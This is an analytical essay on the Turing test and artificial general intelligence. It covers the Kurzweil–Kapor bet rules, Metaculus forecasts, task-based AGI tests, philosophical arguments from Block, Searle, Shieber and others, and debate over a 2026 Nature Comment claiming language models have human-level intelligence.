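KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his, and a third person who holds a middle position. The committee chooses three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three humans by text for two hours, so one trial includes 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the humans may all invent life stories.

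The computer then has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three humans.

The condition about verdicts is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the judges can't tell the witnesses apart and each guesses which of the four is the machine. Each judge is wrong with probability 3/4, so the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³, or about 84%. Even if each judge could pick out the machine half the time, twice the rate of guessing, the machine would satisfy this condition in half of all trials.

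The ranking is stricter. Suppose all three judges mistake the same awkward human for the machine, rank the real machine just above that person, and rank the other two humans higher. The machine has fooled all three judges, but it fails because it outranks only one human.

The scoring still leaves a lot to luck, because each trial has only three judges. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the machine must pass. The test is hard because the interviews are long and, if the committee chooses well, the judges are skilled. The rules don't require expert judges, though Kapor sits on the committee and can argue for them.

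Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil expected researchers to build one by reverse-engineering the human brain. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found Goostman inadequate, even though a pass would have supported his side of the bet, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

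In April 2026 the bet's page still showed no winner. The San Diego results could not settle the bet, since their longest games lasted fifteen minutes and the bet's committee did not run them. Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. Metaculus users answering Barnett's (2020) *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him 60% in July 2025. Manifold's question depends on the Long Now Foundation announcing a winner, so its traders also had to allow for the chance that nobody would organise the test properly.

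Metaculus users were less confident on a separate question about when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" test. Their median date in October 2025 was May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. Fewer people answered this question, so the gap between the two forecasts may reflect who answered. It may also mean that forecasters do not expect the bet's judges to be well informed.

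### The two Metaculus questions about AGI

Metaculus users have also spent years forecasting two dates for AGI, and both questions include a Turing test among their conditions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when a single unified system will be able to do four things. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal
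- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The companion question, on the "first general AI system", is harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, in which the judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. On written tests, it must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming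 problems at the first attempt.

Language models have done well on pronoun puzzles and school mathematics for years, so the weakly general question now depends on the Turing test and the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business school professor Ethan Mollick thought in February 2026 that only the game remained. He credited GPT-3 with passing the pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

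Mollick's count is generous, because he credited three models with conditions that a single system has to meet. A newer model could probably handle both the puzzles and the exam, so his treatment of the Turing test matters more. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Students and paid online workers making small talk do not obviously qualify. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, ranks the Loebner condition as the hardest of the four because it is the only one that lets an opponent aim questions at the system's weaknesses.

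The game remains an obstacle. A player of *Montezuma's Revenge* must do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback, and the 100-hour limit rules out learning by endless repetition. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI had met the question's conditions in spirit by 2020 and that the game requirement is keeping it open. AI companies also have little commercial reason to attempt an Atari game under these exact rules, so the date may partly depend on when someone decides to try.

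The forecasts should therefore be read with care. This table gives the median forecast date for weakly general AI at five points in time, starting just before Jones and Bergen first reported a pass in March 2025.

| When forecasters gave the date | Median date | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 |
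| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 11 |

After February 2025, the Metaculus median date for AGI first moved six months earlier. Between October 2025 and July 2026 it moved ten months later, but nine months had passed, so forecasters expected to wait about as long as before. A forecast date drifts like this when the question's condition remains unmet and forecasters learn little about when it will be met. Someone who compared only February 2025 with July 2026 would miss the earlier move and might conclude that a machine had passed the Turing test and forecasters had responded by expecting AGI later.

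The latest Metaculus medians are much earlier, at 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. A year before, the median for the first general AI system was June 2033. Forecasters also placed a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their forecasts, and others may believe that a qualifying system exists but Metaculus has not recognised it. These changes don't isolate the effect of the San Diego result. The forecast for weakly general AI may also depend on an Atari game, which makes it a poor measure of how close people think AGI is.

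### Tests that set the machine to work

Some proposed tests of AGI don't require a machine to pass as human. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029 and defined it through tasks, such as turning published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Other experts raised the pool to $500,000 and the writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022), but Musk did not reply.

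Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, proposed the Turing-AGI Test at New Year 2026. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) describes a test in which a machine or a skilled professional receives a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator and have it take calls with ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

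Ng wanted to counter what he saw as hype, because companies that promise AGI soon usually define it in a way that is easy to meet. He thinks the Loebner Prize rewarded fake typing errors, and Weintraub's program did produce some garbled words in 1991. He also objects to fixed benchmarks, because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. A judge who makes up new work for each test avoids this problem.

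Several days of training and feedback also show whether a machine can learn something and use it days later, which a short chat cannot show. Generality is harder to establish, because a system that takes calls well for a week may be unable to keep accounts. Ng relies on the judge being free to choose any kind of work, but one judge can try only one or two jobs. A convincing pass would need many judges and very different jobs, and Ng does not say how many.

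Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft AI, proposed a business test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman 2023). He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to invent a product, write a business plan, find a manufacturer and put the product on sale (Fortune 2023). Suleyman said he wanted to know what a machine could achieve in the world, not whether it was intelligent. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported that Suleyman added the word "legally" when he restated the test in January 2026, and that he described the goal as "artificial capable intelligence", a milestone on the way to AGI rather than AGI itself.

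The technology website Hackaday objected that most people would fail this test, so failure cannot show a lack of intelligence. It also joked that, given enough time, a spreadsheet could do as well by picking mutual funds, but the limit of a few months rules that out. Luck is a more serious problem. If an AI had only a 1% chance of success and its owners ran 100 copies, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, and the public might hear only about that one. A fair test would fix the number of attempts in advance.

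Metaculus users gave Suleyman's test a 12% chance of being passed before 2030 when they last answered in September 2025, compared with 85% for Kurzweil's side of the bet. AI agents have improved a good deal since, so the 12% may be out of date.

### Conversation or work

| Test | Length | Judge | Task | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize, 1991 | About 7 minutes per witness | Ten members of the public | Chat on one topic | Skill at hiding a program's limits |
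| Goostman's contest, 2014 | 5 minutes for two chats at once | 30 people | Open chat | Skill at excusing poor answers |
| Loebner silver medal, 2018 rules | 25 minutes per pair of witnesses | Four people | Open chat | Humanlike talk under sustained questioning |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per witness | Three people whom a committee chooses | Open chat | Humanlike talk across many subjects |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Under 100 hours of play for the game | Informed judges, then test scores | Chat, pronoun puzzles, mathematics, Atari game | One system's ability at four unlike tasks |
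| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2 hours for the chat | Adversarial judges, then test scores and a demonstration | Chat with images and audio, exams, programming, model car | Broad ability, including some robotics |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Several days | A person who designs the work | Unannounced remote work | Ability to learn and do a job |
| Suleyman's test | A few months | The market | Turning $100,000 into $1 million | Ability to plan and run a business |

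The Kurzweil–Kapor test is still a conversation test, but two hours is long enough for a judge to set the witness tasks. A judge could teach the witness an invented card game and then play it, or ask for a short story and demand changes to the ending. Goostman would have failed such tasks within ten minutes. A machine that did well would need wide knowledge and the ability to reason about something new.

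A machine trying to win Kurzweil's bet would also have to avoid showing too much knowledge. Steve Worswick, who wrote Mitsuku, the chatbot that won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, has pointed out that a machine that knows the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that has no idea, although it is more useful. To pass Ng's test, the machine would have to stop concealing its knowledge, because a call centre manager would be pleased with an operator who knew every answer.

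Like Turing's game, Ng's test is hard to prepare for because the judge can ask for anything and compares the machine with a real person, but the machine does not have to seem human. This makes the test a better guide to AGI if AGI is defined by the work a system can do, as in OpenAI's definition. Suleyman's test is further from Turing's because it needs no human competitor and its result is a sum of money. The Metaculus questions combine conversation, school exams and practical tasks, and a system can fail them for reasons unrelated to conversation or employment.

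According to KurzweilAI, a machine has demonstrated human-level intelligence if judges cannot reliably tell it from a human. A pass under the bet's rules would be much stronger evidence of such intelligence than Goostman's result was, but it would not show whether the machine could hold a job for a week.

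## Whether any conversation could prove intelligence

Philosophers have asked whether even the best possible conversation test could prove that a machine is intelligent. Their main arguments are decades older than today's language models.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument that no conversation could prove intelligence. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, so a dull person counts as intelligent.

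Block first made the test as strong as he could. Human judges can be gullible, as many of ELIZA's users were, or prejudiced against a machine with an odd style. He therefore left the judge out and considered the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. If a machine could have that capacity and still lack intelligence, passing an ordinary Turing test would not prove intelligence either.

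He then described such a machine. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's side makes sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they write that side as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha might have spoken. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

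The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything an interrogator types for an hour, so it would pass any Turing test of that length.
2. The machine is not intelligent. It only matches text and copies out the next line, and Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".
3. Therefore passing the test, or even being able to pass it every time, is not sufficient for intelligence.

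The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Block defends the second premise by describing a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. He seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters came up with all of his moves. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it before the conversation began.

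Block argues that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own and not its programmers', just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did much to produce it. His objection to the table is that looking up a line is too simple a process to count as thinking.

Block claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible conversation does not involve intelligence. He did not require a machine to work like a human brain, and he was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. His argument means that a transcript alone cannot prove that a language model is intelligent, though it does not show that language models lack intelligence.

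### How large the table would be

The obvious objection to the first premise is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the interrogator types just 300 characters, the limit for a single message in the San Diego games. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>443</sup>, possible strings. Most are gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, which means each character is on average about as hard to predict as a coin toss. By that estimate, about 2<sup>300</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, of the strings are plausible English.

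The table needs at least one reply for each possible first message. One physicist estimates that the whole universe can store only about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, so the replies to first messages alone would fill it.

Block assumed that there were 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation would use about 100 of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. He knew this number was enormous, but replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

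He also suggested ways to make a smaller machine. Real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might need just a modest table and some of ELIZA's tricks. But such a machine would no longer be a pure table, and it is a guess that one could exist. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objects to such guesses in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), arguing that the table in the thought experiment must be exhaustive and must not depend on a vaguely imagined set of tricks.

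### Strong evidence instead of proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that this makes no practical difference, because a real machine that passed the test would almost certainly not be a lookup table.

He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Someone who cannot check a claim completely can ask random questions until luck no longer plausibly explains the right answers. Suppose a general capacity for conversation means being able to respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. If an interrogator tries *k* of them at random, the probability that a machine without this capacity does well on at least three-quarters is less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000.

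A machine that relied on memorised replies would therefore have to store a large share of all the replies it could ever need, including replies to questions nobody asked. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with the length of the questioning. Shieber sets the storage capacity of the universe at 10<sup>200</sup> bits, which is deliberately far too high. Even so, about 670 characters of questions, which is around 140 words or less than a minute of speech, would be too many for any stored table of replies. If his estimate were too low by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, the limit would still be under five minutes.

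Shieber later reduced the limit further in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines* (2014) by accounting for the time the machine needs to fetch its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so replies stored billions of light years away would be useless in a short conversation. According to his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), no memorising machine could pass a test lasting more than a few seconds.

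The calculation depends on interrogators asking unpredictable questions. Most of the San Diego interrogators made small talk, and a much smaller table can cover questions about the weather or somebody's job. An interrogator who typed random letters and asked for them backwards would make memorisation much harder. With 30 symbols, each random character carries almost five bits, so about 135 characters would exceed Shieber's limit for the whole universe. Joseph Weintraub said a similar trick would have unmasked his own program in 1991.

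Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument. He has not shown that everything that passes the test is intelligent, because some compact process other than memorisation might pass without thinking. Block had suggested that a computer might predict a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in their body. It would need no gigantic table, but Block thought it would arguably not be thinking. This example is much less convincing than the table, since the computer would reproduce everything that happens in a thinking person's brain. Block made a similar claim about a computer that worked from a theory of the person's psychology, but Shieber reports that in 2002 Block said this claim went too far.

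The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended the original argument in February 2026, in comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous article about a *Nature* Comment claiming that AGI had arrived. He called the point about the table's size "true but beside the point". The table shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, which leaves open how large such a system has to be. He added that language models prove it can be much smaller than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which the *Nature* Comment disputes.

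Maudlin's other, better argument is that when people infer intelligence from behaviour, they are looking for the best explanation and should use everything they know. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but would have to look harder if the shop also sold convincing imitations. Likewise, it is reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's conversation partly because we know the person has a human brain, and we lack that evidence for a computer.

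This is right, but we also know that physical limits on storage rule out the table, which counts in the machine's favour. Maudlin's point about size is correct if the question is what intelligence consists of. Shieber's argument is more useful for deciding what to believe about a real machine that has passed a demanding test.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* goes further than Block's. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to find which symbols to copy out and pass back. The rules are so good that his answers pass for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

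Block's argument applies only to machines that work in one crude way. Searle's rulebook can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, so if he is right, no computer can understand anything just by running a program, however well it talks.

The main reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand English though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that the memorised program understands Chinese even though he doesn't, but it may seem strange to say that one man's head holds an understanding he has no access to.

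The disagreement is about how far to trust an intuition about a very unusual case. Shieber dismisses Searle's argument as an article of faith. Block warns that intuitions about people hidden inside machines are easy to manipulate, and he believes that some systems of this kind would be intelligent. More conversation with the room cannot settle the disagreement, because its answers would be the same whether or not it understood.

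### Questions that only a human could answer

Block and Searle describe things that pass the test without thinking. The cognitive scientist Robert French was interested in the opposite case, where something that thinks fails the test. His 1990 paper *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* argues that an interrogator can ask questions whose answers depend on having grown up as a human.

In one of French's questions, the witness has to rate, from 0 to 10, how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal. Nobody has been taught the answer, but most English speakers will feel the name is terrible because they have absorbed thousands of associations between sounds, words and things. French's interrogator asks a group of people such questions before the test and then checks which witness's ratings are closer to theirs. An intelligent being from another planet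 might therefore be identified as non-human even if it spoke excellent English.

French compares the Turing test to a test of flight devised by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly. If they accept only things that fly exactly like a seagull, they will reject helicopters and bats. In his view, the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence, which is shaped by human bodies and culture, not intelligence in general.

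Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail the test, and Shieber regards this as uncontroversial. The San Diego results are a practical example, because the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more intelligent.

French also expected that a computer would have to experience the world as people do before it could answer his questions well. This now looks doubtful, because people's associations leave traces in their writing, and developers train language models on huge amounts of it. According to Gonçalves, one scientific discovery from machines passing the test is that a machine can master language by deriving meaning from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. However, the San Diego games did not test French's method, because the interrogators had no survey of human ratings to compare with the witnesses' answers.

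### Dennett's defence of a demanding test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought critics underestimated how hard Turing's test was. In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, he argued that the test was strong enough as Turing conceived it, with an interrogator free to ask about anything, and he challenged anyone to improve on it.

One of his examples is a joke in which a genie grants an Irishman two wishes. The man asks for a pint of Guinness and is delighted that the glass refills itself as he drinks. For his second wish, he asks for another one. The interrogator asks the witness to explain the story and say whether it is funny or sad. To answer well, the witness has to see that a second bottomless glass is useless, that the man has wasted a wish that could have brought him almost anything, and that he was too pleased with the first glass to notice. A single question can therefore test a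 great deal of knowledge about the world and people.

Dennett accepted that weakened versions of the Turing test were easy to pass. If the organisers limit the conversation to one topic or tell the judges not to ask awkward questions, as they did at the first Loebner contest, a program needs much less knowledge to pass. His defence of the test therefore doesn't cover most of the tests that machines have passed.

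In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport applies a later version of this distinction to language models, Dennett's contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In friendly conversation, a "credulous" judge accepts the machine's replies as those of an intelligent person. Aggressive probing requires an "incredulous" judge, an expert who looks for particular features of intelligence. Rapaport concludes that language models have passed with credulous judges but have not generally convinced incredulous ones.

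Rapaport lists 18 things an incredulous judge might look for, including making and carrying out one's own plans, learning from experience, caring about truth and being aware of what one is saying. He admits that models improve almost daily and that some of his list may already be out of date. For example, AI agents can now plan and carry out long tasks, so his statement that language models only react is too strong.

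Other items on the list can't be verified from the text alone. Rapaport grants that some models ask questions, but doubts that they do so out of real curiosity, since they may ask only because a question is a likely continuation of the conversation. An interrogator would read the same question in either case, so a judge who insists on real curiosity is asking, as Searle did, what is happening inside the room.

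Dennett's defence also relies on the assumption that nothing could do well under open questioning without being able to do many other intelligent things. This holds better for people than for language models. Someone who can explain the joke about the genie will almost certainly remember it tomorrow, but GPT-5, which reads and writes well, could not store new memories. Even a demanding interrogator therefore has to test each ability separately.

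### What a forecaster of AGI needs to know

Block's and Searle's arguments are about what has to happen inside a machine for it to think or understand, while most definitions of AGI are about what a machine can do. If a table could somehow store the right response to every situation in an office, it would meet a definition based on office work, and it would put as many people out of work as a machine that understood what it was doing. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to do most jobs, or break into computer networks, needs to know about its abilities.

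Rapaport similarly thinks that AI's effects on society depend less on whether a language model is really intelligent than on whether people treat it as intelligent and trust its output. When he looked up the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary also listed Grier as an associate professor of science and technology policy, because it had merged two men with the same name. A reader who believed the summary would have been wrong whether or not the system understood anything.

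Gonçalves suspects that critics lower their opinion of a task once a machine can do it, a habit known as the "AI effect". He asks who would have said, before language models, that learning and using a language required no intelligence. This is a fair challenge to people who dismiss the recent results, but it doesn't answer Block's argument, because he described his table more than 40 years before a language model passed the test.

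A forecaster still has one reason to care how a machine works, because knowing this helps to predict what the machine will do in untested situations. Block's table would produce perfect replies for an hour and then run out of them. A smaller table would fail at the first question its programmers had not foreseen, while a machine that had learned general methods might be able to answer it.

Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which can show whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet why their sonnet compares someone to a summer's day when "a spring day" might do as well, and the poet replies that it wouldn't scan. As Rapaport points out, a language model's explanation of its own words may not describe how it produced them, and the same may be true of people. But a forecaster doesn't need the explanation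 to be accurate. If the machine keeps giving good answers to questions that nobody could have prepared it for, it has an ability that it can use elsewhere.

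## The 2026 claim in Nature that human-level AI has arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards and that the machines Turing imagined now exist. The article is a Comment, an opinion piece that *Nature* invited, and not a peer-reviewed paper. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, who are philosophers, wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen, who works in both linguistics and computer science. Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing tests.

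### From behaviour to general intelligence

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, writing about the Comment for the University of California, explains that they divide this into breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within those domains. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one task but has no breadth, so it is not generally intelligent. The authors set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary.

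They then remove requirements that people don't meet. Nobody knows everything, even in their own field, and nobody can do every cognitive task, so AGI doesn't have to either. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or outperform people, since outperforming people would be superintelligence. Chen concludes that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

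The evidence for the claim is behaviour. We judge whether other people understand by their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. The authors say that language models now provide more of this evidence than we ask of a person. They think it is a double standard to accept such evidence for people but reject it for machines.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, questioned the assumption that humans have general intelligence. The authors think Turing would have shared that assumption. Easwaran pointed out that Turing described a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that another computer can, but it isn't clear that he thought of intelligence as universal in the same way. The argument can still hold if "general intelligence" just means the range of abilities that people have, but then the authors need to show that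 language models have that range.

One good performance is better evidence of a person's other abilities than of a language model's. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on *g*.

Abilities are correlated across language models to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which many different capabilities rose with the amount of computing power used in training. A larger model is therefore usually better than a smaller one at many things, but a model at expert level in mathematics may still be worse than an ordinary adult at something else.

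### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and his co-authors hold that no single test is decisive. They sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty:

- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

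They say the best language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because very few people would reach it.

The Turing test is therefore the least demanding part of their case. The philosopher Patrick Lin, after a quick look at the Comment, suspected that it depended crucially on behaviourism and the Turing test. It does depend on behaviour, but the case would lose little without the Turing test. A system that can solve PhD-level problems and explain the solutions in clear prose has already shown that it is literate. Examiners set their questions in advance, so a good interrogator could still add something by following up on strange answers, though the small talk in San Diego added much less.

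The evidence also comes from different systems. GPT-4.5 achieved the 73% win rate in San Diego, with the help of a persona prompt, but the olympiad golds of July 2025 went to other models. A claim about "current language models" can combine the successes of several systems, whereas a definition of AGI concerns what one system can do. One contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, even doubted that "an LLM" is a single thing that could be intelligent. This goes too far, since anyone can give one named model a set of tests, but it is a useful reminder to do so.

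The expert tier also faces a more general doubt. The AI researcher François Chollet, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises him, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can raise with enough training data. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising scores don't establish general intelligence because the available benchmarks don't test everything it requires. A defender of the Comment could fairly reply, about any one skill, that people also acquire it through training and that it would be odd to hold this against a machine. But olympiads and PhD-level questions mostly have the same format, a written problem with a checkable answer, and much of what people do with their minds doesn't come in that format.

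Legal judgment is an example. According to Brian Leiter's blog, law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The blog's explanation is that the models learned from written decisions, and judges, especially in appeal courts, often have reasons they don't write down.

### Autonomy, bodies, learning and false statements

Language models don't set their own goals, and the authors accept that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start a task, but they deny that this counts against intelligence. They compare a language model to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers, but only when asked.

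Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, thinks this reply is far too quick. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. If so, the oracle is not a counterexample, because it would be knowledgeable but not generally intelligent. OpenAI's definition of AGI, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, also requires "highly autonomous systems", so an oracle would not meet it no matter how accurate its answers were.

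Conner added that, on this view, language models could not become generally intelligent even in principle. That conclusion is much harder to accept now that AI agents choose their own intermediate steps during long tasks. A person still usually chooses the overall goal, but most employees also work toward goals that someone else chose.

On embodiment, the authors argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Conner objects that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative throughout his life. He also thinks the argument for embodiment is that a mind may need to act on its surroundings and learn from the results, not that it needs limbs.

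The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, develops this argument in a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It says that a system that only reads text or watches video usually learns which things occur together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. AAAI also concedes that a system does not strictly need a body to learn about causes. This weakens the objection considerably, because a program that runs experiments on a computer also acts and observes the results. Having a body may be the best way to learn some kinds of common sense without being necessary for intelligence.

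Learning efficiency is a harder problem for the Comment. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. The authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi answered that the difference in data is so great that children and models must be learning in different ways, with children recognising a pattern and models relying on quantity.

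The chess comparison works for skills the model already has. But learning something new is itself a cognitive task, and people do it every week at work. The evidence on whether models can do the same is mixed. A contributor to Leiter Reports points to research in which models pick up an unfamiliar pattern from examples in the prompt. So a model can learn quickly within a session, but what it learned is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it.

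The Nature article argues that models now make things up less often, and that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Freschi objects that a model's mistakes can be completely unlike a person's. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions they are likely to get wrong, while a model's errors are much less predictable. This second objection is better, because in practice people need to know when to check an answer. A colleague who is wrong 5% of the time and knows when they are unsure may be more useful than a machine that is wrong 2% of the time without warning.

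### Whether the definition changes midway

Daniel Story noticed a possible inconsistency in the Comment. It defines AGI by what humans can do, but when critics say that some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body, it accuses them of bias towards humans. Story replies that the definition itself was centred on humans. The alien on the radio might be intelligent, but if controlling a body is a core cognitive ability, the alien does not have AGI as the Comment defines it.

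The authors could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task. Hendrycks and his co-authors also leave out motor skills, in order to measure the mind and not the machinery attached to it. But that answer covers only physical abilities. Remembering last week's meeting is a cognitive task, so a critic can make Story's point about memory instead of movement.

David Duffy, also writing on Daily Nous, defends the claim by comparing language models to people with neurological damage, such as patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who struggle to form new memories. He does not think such a deficit means that a person lacks general intelligence. He seems right about the patients, but someone with severe amnesia does not meet the Comment's opening definition, which requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. The example shows that a person can be generally intelligent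 without meeting that definition, and the case for calling language models generally intelligent is stronger than the case for saying they can do almost everything people can do.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus makes a related complaint in *Turing cycles*. He thinks the Comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI and often use interchangeably with superintelligence. The Comment distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, but Magnus says readers will still think of C-3PO or Commander Data. He also regards human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the Comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

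Magnus's view also explains why people disagree about the date. According to Scientific American, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree even about the year. On Leiter's blog, one philosopher wrote that language models had reached human-level intelligence more than two years before the Comment appeared, and the next commenter disagreed.

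### The two black boxes

Maudlin's objection was about a hypothetical machine, a lookup table that could produce the same behaviour without intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* printed in reply to the Comment, makes an objection about existing language models. He says that Chen and his co-authors compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models, and we know that they work by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Vannacci argues that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any need to mention intelligence. He concludes that to establish AGI, we would need behaviour that the mechanism could not fully account for.

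This standard is too strict. Every machine has some mechanism that accounts for what it does, so no machine whose engineers understood it could qualify, yet Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. Saying that a model "predicts the next token" also explains less than he suggests, because it describes the output but not how the model works out which token should come next in a proof nobody has written before. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, says researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

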